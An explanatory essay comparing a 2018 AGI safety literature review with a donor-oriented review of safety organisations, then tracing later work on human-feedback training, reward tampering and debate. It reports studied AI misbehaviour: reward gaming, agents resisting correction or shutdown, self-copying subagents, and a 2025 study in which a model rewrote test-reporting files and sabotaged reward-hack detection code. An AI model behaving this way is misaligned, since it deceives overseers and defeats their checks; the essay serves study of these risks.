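# Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 "AGI Safety Literature Review" and what became of the field it described

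## How the survey divided the field in 2018

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI safety researchers study how people could give such a system the right goals, keep it under control and repair it if they got something wrong. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter surveyed this research as of spring 2018.

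The survey exists in two versions. The extended version is dated 22 May 2018 and runs to about twenty pages, excluding references. The conference version takes up nine pages in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Stockholm that July.

All three authors worked at the Australian National University (ANU). Marcus Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Gary Lea came from law and policy, and the World Economic Forum's page *Gary Lea* lists him as a visiting researcher in AI regulation. Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, dates from the same month as the survey, according to the references in *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that tamper with their feedback. Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*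 (June 2018) lists Everitt at both ANU and the AI laboratory DeepMind. The extended version of the survey has "this chapter" where the conference version has "this article". That wording and the shared date hint at a link with the thesis, though a chapter planned for another book would explain them equally well.

"AGI Safety Literature Review" was intended as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references for newcomers to the field and for established AI researchers who wanted an overview. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had published an extensive survey in 2014, sorted by type of response: actions by society, external constraints on an AI, and designs meant to make it safe from within. Everitt, Lea and Hutter thought the field had grown significantly since then, and they organized their review around problems instead. It covers how to think about AGI, when it might arrive, the problems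 it poses, design ideas for solving them, and public policy, in that order. Because problems and design ideas have separate sections, a reader can accept that a problem is real and still doubt every proposed solution.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter gave a practical reason and a scientific one for studying AGI safety even though AGI did not exist. A city may require earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is unlikely, and they thought AGI was much more likely than that. They also found the question of how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves interesting in its own right.

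### Reinforcement learning, AIXI and the picture of AGI

The survey takes reinforcement learning (RL) for granted. RL trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. The agent learns whatever behaviour brings in the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, so that it maximises

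r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Nothing in this sum refers to what the designers had in mind. If they wrote the reward function badly, the agent will pursue the badly written version.

AIXI is an RL agent with unlimited computing power. It begins with no knowledge of its surroundings and treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about them. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and short, simple explanations count most. As evidence comes in, AIXI discards the programs that fail to predict it and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No real computer can do the full calculation, but the model lets theorists prove things about how an extremely capable agent would behave, before anyone knows how to build one.

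It also fits a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. By that measure AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. In these terms, the survey's basic concern is that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, that one will typically get its way.

The "AGI Safety Literature Review" relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence would therefore not by itself bring better goals, and a very capable system whose goal is to make paperclips would not give it up for a more worthwhile one. Some intermediate goals, however, are useful to almost any agent. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better by improving itself,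 staying in existence with its goals intact and acquiring resources. Everitt, Lea and Hutter allow for exceptions. An agent might, for instance, change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with it more readily.

Eric Drexler did not accept the picture of AGI as a single agent with a goal. In a private communication reported in the survey, he argued that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process exceeded human intelligence, without any goal-directed agent. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen doubted that this would last, since competing developers would have strong incentives to turn their tools into agents. The survey leaves the disagreement open, but most of what follows in it concerns agents.

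Everitt and colleagues collected three polls on when AGI might arrive. Among 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference, the median date for superhuman AGI was 2045. In a poll of 550 people, the medians for different groups fell between 2040 and 2050. The third poll, with 352 responses from presenters at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, put the date at which AI would do every task better than human workers at 2061. Individual answers ranged from a few years to never. Everitt and colleagues also discussed Toby Walsh's objections to an "intelligence explosion", in which an AGI improves itself faster and faster. Walsh pointed out that a dog that thinks faster still cannot beat a decent human at chess. They replied that an AGI might also think in better ways, and that speed alone could make it very hard to control. They concluded only that AGI within a few decades, followed quickly by something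 beyond human intelligence, was a distinct possibility.

### From research agendas to a list of problems

By 2018 several groups had published agendas listing the problems they thought worth solving, and the survey compares six of these agendas. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its agent foundations agenda dealt mathematically with how an idealised agent should reason and decide. Its machine-learning agenda assumed that future systems would look in many ways like more powerful versions of existing ones, as MIRI explained in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. DeepMind and a group of researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had each tried to turn worries about AGI into concrete machine-learning problems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had the broadest list. The agenda from computer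 scientists at UC Berkeley covered AI systems in general, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter remarked that its connection to AGI had "all but vanished".

Three more groups had no published agenda: Everitt, Lea and Hutter's own university, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The authors inferred an agenda for each from its recent papers.

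| Group | Problems the survey lists for it |
|---|---|
| MIRI, agent foundations | value specification, error tolerance, reliability |
| MIRI, machine learning | detecting ambiguity, imitating humans, goals that generalize, informed oversight, mild optimization, measures of impact, conservative concepts, instrumental incentives |
| DeepMind | reward gaming, side effects, safe exploration, interruptibility, self-modification, behaviour when the supervisor is absent, adversaries, distributional shift |
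| OpenAI and others | safe exploration, reward corruption, scalable oversight, distributional shift, negative side effects |
| FLI | validity, control, verification, security |
| UC Berkeley | robust and explainable decisions; continual, shared and adversarial learning; secure enclaves; architectures for AI |
| ANU (inferred) | reward and data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification, decision theory |
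| CHAI (inferred) | reward learning, corrigibility |
| FHI (inferred) | reward learning, interruptibility, data corruption, side effects, oracles, distillation, safe exploration |

The lists overlap a good deal. Safe exploration, for example, appears under DeepMind, OpenAI and FHI. Some of the agreement is not fully independent, because Everitt also co-wrote DeepMind's agenda and the ANU entry describes work by him and Hutter. Still, the method had an advantage over drawing up a list from scratch, because each entry was something a working group had considered worth working on.

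### The seven problem areas

From the overlaps the authors drew seven clusters of problems: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and societal consequences.

Value specification is the problem of getting an AGI to work towards the right goals. The survey's best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), on an agent that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The agent went round in circles, crashing into obstacles, instead of trying to win. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the designers had added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, to encourage the agent on its way to the finish, and that the agent could collect more of this reward by hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

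This is reward gaming, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward function without doing what the designers wanted. The boat agent earned every point under the rules as written. Reward corruption means interfering with the reward signal, or with the data or function that produces it. If the agent had overwritten the game's score in memory, that would have been corruption, and a better scoring rule would not have helped.

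The two problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. One remedy for gaming is to have the agent learn its reward function from people instead of having designers write it by hand. The agent may then have an incentive to influence the people or data it learns from, and may steer the function towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Everitt and four co-authors had found in 2017 that this incentive shrinks drastically if the agent can check its reward data against several sources.

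The vocabulary was not settled in 2018. Some of Everitt's earlier work used "reward corruption" for any unintended reward, including from gaming. He and Hutter later preferred "reward tampering" for interference with the reward process, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explicitly excludes gaming from the term.

Value specification also covers side effects, the harm an agent does to things its reward function leaves out. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which turns the earth and everyone on it into paperclips. A company that pursues profit and pollutes a river is a milder case. One proposal was to penalise an agent for the size of its impact on the world, but nobody had a satisfactory way to measure impact.

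Reliability concerns whether an agent will keep pursuing the goals its designers gave it. An agent able to rewrite its own software might also rewrite its goals, by accident or on purpose. According to an old argument, it would avoid doing so because a future self with different goals would do worse by its present ones. Everitt and three co-authors had shown in 2016 that this argument holds only if the agent uses a model of the world to evaluate the future by its current goals, can predict how changes to itself would alter its later behaviour, and has goals that do not favour such changes. Common RL methods fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

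Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It is easily confused with reliability, since both concern whether an agent stays on the right path, but the two can conflict. If the designers make a mistake in the reward function, a perfectly reliable agent will keep the mistaken goal and have a reason to resist anyone who tries to fix it. By contrast, Q-learning, a common RL algorithm, learns as though it will always act optimally in future, so it ignores the possibility that someone will alter its software. This makes the agent less reliable, but it also means the algorithm gives the agent no particular reason to prevent the alteration, as corrigibility requires.

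The survey describes several ways to make an agent corrigible. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent to being shut down, or build it to behave as if shutdown will never happen. They can also leave it unsure of its goals, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an agent learns a person's goals while acting alongside that person. If the person reaches for the off switch, the agent takes this as evidence that being off is better. This reasoning depends on the person choosing sensibly. If the agent has reason to think the person is making a mistake, it may ignore the command, and researchers disagreed over whether that was a benefit or a flaw. A fourth proposal was to test an agent continually on simulated ethical problems to catch misbehaviour before it did much harm.

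The security category covers threats from adversaries. Researchers had found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network badly misclassify it. The survey praises a 2017 method for proving mathematically how a network will behave. Its inventors had applied it to networks with 300 nodes in eight layers.

Safe learning is about mistakes during training. A standard RL agent at the time might make on the order of a million catastrophic errors, such as jumping off a cliff in a game, before it learned to avoid them. William Saunders and colleagues had people label dangerous actions, then trained a second network on those labels to block such actions. The second network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

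Intelligibility is the problem of building agents whose decisions people can understand. Later researchers mostly use the term "interpretability", for the study of what happens inside a trained network. The 2018 survey's examples include DeepMind's Psychlab, which applied tests from human psychology to RL agents, and pictures of the features that image-recognition networks respond to.

The societal consequences cluster covers the legal, economic, political and military effects of AGI. The survey's main example is an arms race between states. Only FLI's agenda was broad enough to include this cluster.

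### Less-studied problems

Everitt, Lea and Hutter then listed five problems that had received less attention. One was that an AGI might create subagents to help with its task, perhaps copies of itself on other machines. If people shut down the original, the copies could carry on and make more copies.

The survey also covered malign belief distributions. Paul Christiano, then a prominent safety researcher, had argued in 2016 that the weighted mixture of programs AIXI relies on could itself be dangerous. Some of the programs describe whole worlds, and some of those worlds contain intelligent agents. These agents would have a reason to shape what their world appears to predict, to influence anyone who bases decisions on the mixture. Everitt and colleagues called the argument intricate and were unsure whether it would matter for any practical system.

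The other three problems concern the idea of an agent itself. Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, but a robot is part of the world it acts on. Everitt and Hutter pointed out that such an agent may be able to change its own reward function by acting on the world. The theory of a single agent also does not fit an AI that runs as many copies at once. Finally, an agent that reasons about its own reasoning faces logical limits like those Kurt Gödel found in mathematics, and it may decide to change the principles by which it chooses its actions.

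Everitt, Lea and Hutter conceded that the list might seem esoteric. They defended it with the computer security attitude of guarding against anything not guaranteed to go right, and added that the biggest safety problem might be one nobody had thought of yet.

### Where the weight lies

The seven clusters appear equal in the list of problems but get very unequal space in the rest of the review. Design ideas take up about seven pages of the extended version, roughly four of them on value specification. Security gets two paragraphs and intelligibility one. This is partly because Everitt, Lea and Hutter considered RL the most promising route to AGI, and a great deal would depend on an RL agent's reward function.

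Much of the survey's discussion of reward functions covers ways to learn them. An agent can infer a reward function from what an expert does, as when a computer learned helicopter acrobatics from a human pilot and came to fly better than the pilot. Or it can learn from a person who compares short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. Everitt, Lea and Hutter thought comparisons demanded less of people, who may find it easier to state a preference than to act rationally. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that an observer can learn nothing about a person's goals from behaviour without some assumption about how that person falls short of rationality. For tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided, the survey mentions a proposal, then only weeks old, in which two AI systems debate and a human decides between them.

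Public policy fills about three pages of the review. Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. Governments had policies on AI in general, mostly research funding and early consultations on ethics and law. Some writers wanted a global regulator, while Seth Baum feared that rules would lead researchers to look for ways around them, and preferred to build social norms that made researchers want to work safely. Everitt, Lea and Hutter were uneasy about where events were heading, citing talk of an AI arms race and China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

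For the conference version, Everitt and colleagues kept all seven clusters and cut a good deal around them. These parts of the extended version are missing:

- the short section on the risks AGI might cause, and the problem of agents that reason about their own reasoning;
- the discussion of which moral theory an AGI should follow, including the option of leaving it uncertain between several;
- proposals to copy the human brain, either by emulating a whole brain in software or by borrowing its architecture;
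- the paragraph on decision theory, which deals with how an agent that is part of its environment should calculate the value of its choices;
- boxing, which means restricting an AGI's contact with the world, and oracles, which only answer questions;
- tripwires, such as a reward scale running from −1 to 0, under which an AIXI-like agent would prefer its own destruction, since being dead counts as 0.

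The conference version still mentions a few of these topics briefly. For example, decision theory appears in the definition of reliability, and brain emulation in the argument over an intelligence explosion. It cuts the three polls on timing to one sentence and Baum's suggestions for encouraging safe research to another. It also prints only some of its references, and a footnote directs readers to the extended version for the full list.

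## How Larks reviewed the same research for donors

In December 2018 a pseudonymous writer called Larks posted a long review of AI safety research on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to give and work where they can do the most good. The review covered much of the same research as Everitt, Lea and Hutter's survey, but Larks wanted to know which organisations turned donations into useful safety research most efficiently. Larks had written similar reviews in the two previous years, and compared the job to that of a securities analyst or of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

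### From papers to donations

Larks went through the field one organisation at a time and gave a short opinion of each main paper. The papers ran from December 2017, which the previous review had missed, to late 2018. Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget, to get a rough idea of value for money, and its reserves with its budget for 2019, to see how urgently it needed more:

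years of reserves = (cash and grants) ÷ (2019 budget − funding already committed for the year)

A group with $2m in hand and an annual budget of $3m, $1m of it already promised by donors, would have one year of reserves. Larks thought a year was plenty. One reader objected that a charity that raised money only once a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks agreed that 18 months might be fairer.

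Larks did not count outreach towards a group's output. It was hard to measure, and Larks believed that safety would advance mainly by persuading AI researchers through good technical work. In this view, interesting problems would draw people into the field, and solving some of them would earn it prestige, which would attract more. Larks admitted that judging groups on past papers favoured established ones, and had no firm view on how to weigh work on present-day machine learning against direct reasoning about superintelligent systems.

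The review also depended on the organisations' cooperation. Larks showed drafts to ten of them. Larks had also once been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends at many of the others. After publication, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked Larks to remove the section about it, and Larks reluctantly did so. The director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied with a list of 14 publications the review had missed.

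These are the figures for six of the groups, with Larks' decision on each:

| Organisation | Budget or spending | Reserves | Donation from Larks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $4.8m budgeted for 2019 | about 1.5 years | no |
| CHAI | about $3m budgeted for 2019 | about 2 years | yes |
| CSER | about $1m a year | about 1.25 years | no |
| Ought, which studied ways to automate human-like reasoning | about $1m budgeted for 2019 | about half a year | no, after hesitation |
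| AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive | about $90,000 spent in 2018, $360,000 planned for 2019 | just over a year | no |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | about $140,000 spent in 2018, $500,000 a year planned | about $280,000 in hand | yes |

Larks wrote the decisions in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could form their own view first. CHAI received money for the quality and volume of its papers. Larks preferred GCRI, run by Seth Baum, to CSER. Both groups studied a range of threats to human survival and mostly wrote about strategy, but GCRI had a far smaller budget, and Larks was not sure that it had produced less. Larks thought FHI's research was very good, but Oxford required donors to pay for a researcher's whole contract in advance. Larks also praised the work at ANU, DeepMind and OpenAI, but thought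 a small donor could make no real difference to any of them.

MIRI was the hardest organization to judge. Larks had donated to it for many years and considered its work groundbreaking. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. Larks found that MIRI had published almost nothing that year. Secrecy could be justified, since some safety research might help people build dangerous systems, and Larks did not want donors to push anyone into publishing too early. But donors could not tell whether an organization was doing valuable work in secret or failing to produce anything. One solution was for a few large donors to read the unpublished research and vouch for it. Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI and did not donate to it.

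One weakness of the method was that Larks compared MIRI's and CHAI's 2018 papers with their 2019 budgets. According to figures Larks published a year later, MIRI spent $3.75m in 2018 and CHAI spent $1.45m. MIRI therefore spent about 2.6 times as much as CHAI that year, whereas its 2019 budget was 1.6 times CHAI's. Using the 2018 figures would have strengthened the case for CHAI, but it would not have settled how much a paper was worth, which Larks openly treated as a matter of personal judgement.

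### The same papers in two reviews

Everitt and colleagues could draw on anything written before late May 2018, including I. J. Good's 1966 essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine" and papers from 2000 on inferring goals from behaviour. Larks covered about a year of research but said more about individual papers.

One example is the proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Everitt and colleagues gave it two sentences, while Larks explained why it might work. Each system is trained to win and will therefore point out the other's false claims. If refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, honesty becomes the best strategy. Larks called the paper excellent and liked its experiment, in which two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The debate raised the accuracy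 of the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the judge was not a person, and the question was easy for anyone who could see the whole image, so the result was weak evidence about people judging difficult questions.

The two reviews also differ on Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about inferring goals from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues reported its main conclusion, that the observer needs some assumption about people's irrationality. Larks found that point fairly trivial, since with enough irrationality any goals could lead to any actions. Larks thought the more important result was that preferring simple explanations does not help, because the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour will almost certainly be useless, such as that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing. Designers would therefore have to build in some assumptions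 about human values. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested relying on what people truthfully say about their values, but Larks pointed out that speech is also behaviour, so interpreting it raises the same problem.

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of simple test environments, each designed to reveal one kind of unsafe behaviour. Everitt and colleagues treated it mainly as a list of problems that made up DeepMind's research agenda. Larks asked whether anyone was using the tests. Only one of the papers that cited it in the following year had used them, though the researcher Alex Turner had also used them for a blog post. Larks still thought the paper excellent, and hoped that machine-learning papers would one day routinely report results on such tests.

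The two reviews disagreed openly about public policy. Everitt and colleagues wanted researchers' organisations to work against the growing talk of an arms race. Larks thought governments would adopt no useful policy until leading AI researchers agreed on the need for one, and that lobbying for rules might turn those researchers against the whole subject. Larks also thought that campaigning among the general public was probably harmful on balance. Everitt and colleagues began their policy section with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by authors from 14 organisations. Larks found it a good introduction for policymakers but gave it less weight than Everitt and colleagues did, because it barely covered threats to human survival and because Larks doubted that politicians could do much for AI safety.

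Larks covered some work that appeared too late for the survey. In November 2018 Jan Leike and five co-authors, including Everitt, published DeepMind's agenda for reward modelling, in which an agent learns a reward function from people's evaluations of its behaviour. If a task is too hard for people to evaluate unaided, people first train simpler agents to help them. Larks thought the agenda strongly resembled Christiano's ideas, and that the main news was the DeepMind safety team's decision to concentrate on it.

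Larks left out some older work that the survey had included, such as a 2017 article on interpretability in the online journal *Distill*, which Everitt and colleagues had praised. When a reader asked why *Distill* was missing, Larks replied that interpretability was not really their field and that they had run out of time, especially for work done outside organisations that took donations. Another reader pointed out that most of the journal's contributors had ties to Google, so their work would have fitted in the existing section on Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. That section covered only work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network.

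### What readers made of the survey

Larks gave the survey a short entry under ANU and was glad that someone else had attempted a review. Larks thought that the survey's main value was its one-sentence descriptions of many papers, which could give newcomers a starting point, and that it might also raise the field's standing among academics. People who already knew the field would learn less, because the survey did not discuss the arguments in depth.

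This criticism is mostly fair, although the survey's replies to Toby Walsh on the intelligence explosion do amount to an argument. But the survey was an introductory collection of references, hardly meant to make arguments. The conference version appeared in the survey track at IJCAI, where most readers would have been AI researchers from outside AGI safety. Larks was writing for donors, many of whom already knew the organisations.

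A second complaint concerned the survey's organisation. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), an interview about moving into AI safety, Carey, a research fellow at FHI, recommended one of Everitt's other papers for people interested in theory but said there were no great literature reviews yet. A commenter on the forum copy later qualified that remark. This was almost certainly Carey, since the comment begins by correcting what "I" should have said in the interview. He wrote that the survey was "OK" and covered a lot of ground, but was by then a couple of years old and "didn't organize the work in a way that was satisfying for me". He did not explain what arrangement would have been better.

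Another reader had suggested the *AI Alignment Research Overview* by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt joined the discussion and said that its references were far from exhaustive, but that it explained in detail why people were interested in each line of research. Larks began recommending it to technical readers in 2019, partly because it was arranged by topic. In 2021 Larks added Everitt, Lea and Hutter's survey to the recommended introductions, with a warning about its age.

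### What became of the organisations

Several of the organisations with their own headings in Larks' review have since closed or merged. By 2021 Oxford had stopped FHI from raising funds, for reasons Larks could not discover, and FHI closed in April 2024. Its governance researchers had already left in 2021 to form an independent Centre for the Governance of AI, partly so that their leader, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which Larks had covered in a separate section.

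In 2019 MIRI kept its non-disclosure policy, expanded, and spent $6m. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. CHAI outlasted FHI, and by 2021 it had members at Princeton and Cornell as well as Berkeley.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work more than once. In April 2019, Irving's *Safety at OpenAI* sorted that work under four headings: reflection, clarity, foresight and robustness. In 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, the first author of DeepMind's reward-modelling agenda, was one of its two leaders. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Amodei had co-founded Anthropic in 2021, too late for either review to have a heading for it.

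Other researchers moved too. Everitt had left ANU for DeepMind by the time Larks' review came out. Rohin Shah, who started the *Alignment Newsletter* as a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2018, also went to DeepMind. Irving joined the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Hilton, Marie_DB, Irving and colleagues, set out the institute's case for debate as a solution to part of the alignment problem. Larks had filed debate under OpenAI, whereas Everitt, Lea and Hutter's heading for it, value specification, still fitted.

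The division by problem therefore remained the more useful guide to the research. Larks also moved towards it, and by 2019 was labelling papers by topic within each organisation's section. CIRL had its own label in 2019 but not in 2021, when Larks was using broader labels for value learning and interpretability.

The division by organisation was nevertheless more useful to donors, who have to choose whom to fund. It also included facts that a list of problems would leave out, such as MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results. But Larks was already looking for an alternative in 2018, and planned to start funding individual researchers after they had done useful work, with no application process.

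## Areas that grew: human feedback, interpretability and public policy

More people now research and publish papers on training AI systems on human preferences, and companies have started using this method in systems that the public relies on. Debate between AI systems has so far produced mostly research.

Conference papers give one measure of the first kind of growth. The machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers. There were 9 in 2019 and 999 in 2026, a rise from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. These are the areas closest to the subjects of this section:

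| Research area | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers | Nearest cluster in the 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | intelligibility |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | value specification |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | security |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% | security |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided) | 164 | 7% | value specification |
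| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% | societal consequences |

The border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness is vague, and a title and abstract do not always show whether a paper counts as safety research. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Policy researchers seldom publish at these conferences, so the 26 papers are a poor measure of the size of their field. One estimate for 2025, based on staff pages and a good deal of guesswork, put about 600 people in full-time technical safety work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

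Safety remains a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory tracks research across all of science, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research grew quickly up to the end of 2023, with an especially big jump that year, but from a very low base.

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety area at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022. Its best-known problem is now the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company pays hundreds of outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and by October 2026 it had an automated system that found at least as much as they did in a comparison that covered the company's safeguards against biological weapons.

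### Learning a reward function from comparisons

The survey gave a single paragraph to the method that later became the most widely used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train RL agents on tasks that people can recognise as done well but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a formula. A person could in principle supply every reward, but RL agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the researchers trained a second network, now usually called a reward model, to predict the person's judgements and supply the reward instead.

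Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the predicted reward. The software picks two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model then adjusts itself to fit all the answers collected so far. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, it puts the chance that the person prefers the first at

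e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random.

Most of the people who compared clips were contractors given a one- or two-sentence task description. They spent three to five seconds on an average pair. With 700 comparisons, agents that never saw the true reward nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better than the standard RL algorithm on the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress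 towards overtaking. The human-feedback results came from one run per task, so small differences mean little. The most striking result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one researcher's time.

The timing of the feedback mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

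With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the full method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used RL to adjust the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The penalty guards against the problem seen in Pong, since a model that stays close to its starting point also stays close to the answers people have judged. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),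 for ChatGPT later that year.

Developers have since changed nearly every part of the method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had an AI system make many of the comparisons, guided by written principles. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers came to rely on automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way in 2025, and kept learned preferences for questions that no program could mark. Automatic checks save much human effort, but they are reward functions written by designers, so they bring back the problem of gaming that learned rewards were supposed to reduce.

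### Corrupted rewards, in theory and in practice

The survey noted that an agent with a learned reward may tamper with the data it learns from. Its main evidence was a mathematical result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives every situation a true reward, which the designers care about, and an observed reward, which is all the agent sees. The two agree in most situations but differ in corrupt ones, as when a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

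Their first theorem shows that an agent with no information about where corruption occurs can guarantee very little. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst agent does. A second theorem shows that losses can still be near-maximal when the number of corrupt situations is limited. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot tell which observations to doubt.

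In ordinary RL, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while standing there. If it can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, such as from a person's evaluation or a story, it can cross-check the reports. If at most q situations are corrupt, more than 2q independent vantage points are enough to find the true reward, because a majority of the reports must be right. With one corrupt situation, three reports are enough. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report and that most vantage points are unaffected. This is a reasonable model of a faulty sensor, but if human raters share a bias, such as a liking for flattery, every report will contain the same error and a majority vote will not remove it.

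In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in a language model. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat. One trick was to return an object that would register as equal to whatever answer the test checked for. Another was to rewrite the file that controls how the test software reports results, so that failures showed up as passes.

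Under the definitions used here, the first trick is gaming, because the test ran as written and gave the wrong result. The second is corruption, because the model interfered with the process that produced its reward. The 2017 theorem helps only with the second trick. A separate copy of the tests, out of the model's reach, would expose the altered report, but the false object would pass every copy that made the same comparison.

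Learning to cheat also led the model to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting did not stop the cheating, but it reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the cheats easy to find, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of reward hacking than about how often it arises.

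### Debate

Debate is meant for tasks where people cannot judge an answer unaided, so their comparisons would train a reward model badly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea in 2018 with an analogy from the theory of computation. A full argument branches at every disputable claim and may be too large for anyone to read. In a debate, the two sides pick out one branch, and the judge checks only the claim at its end. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can in theory settle any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took.

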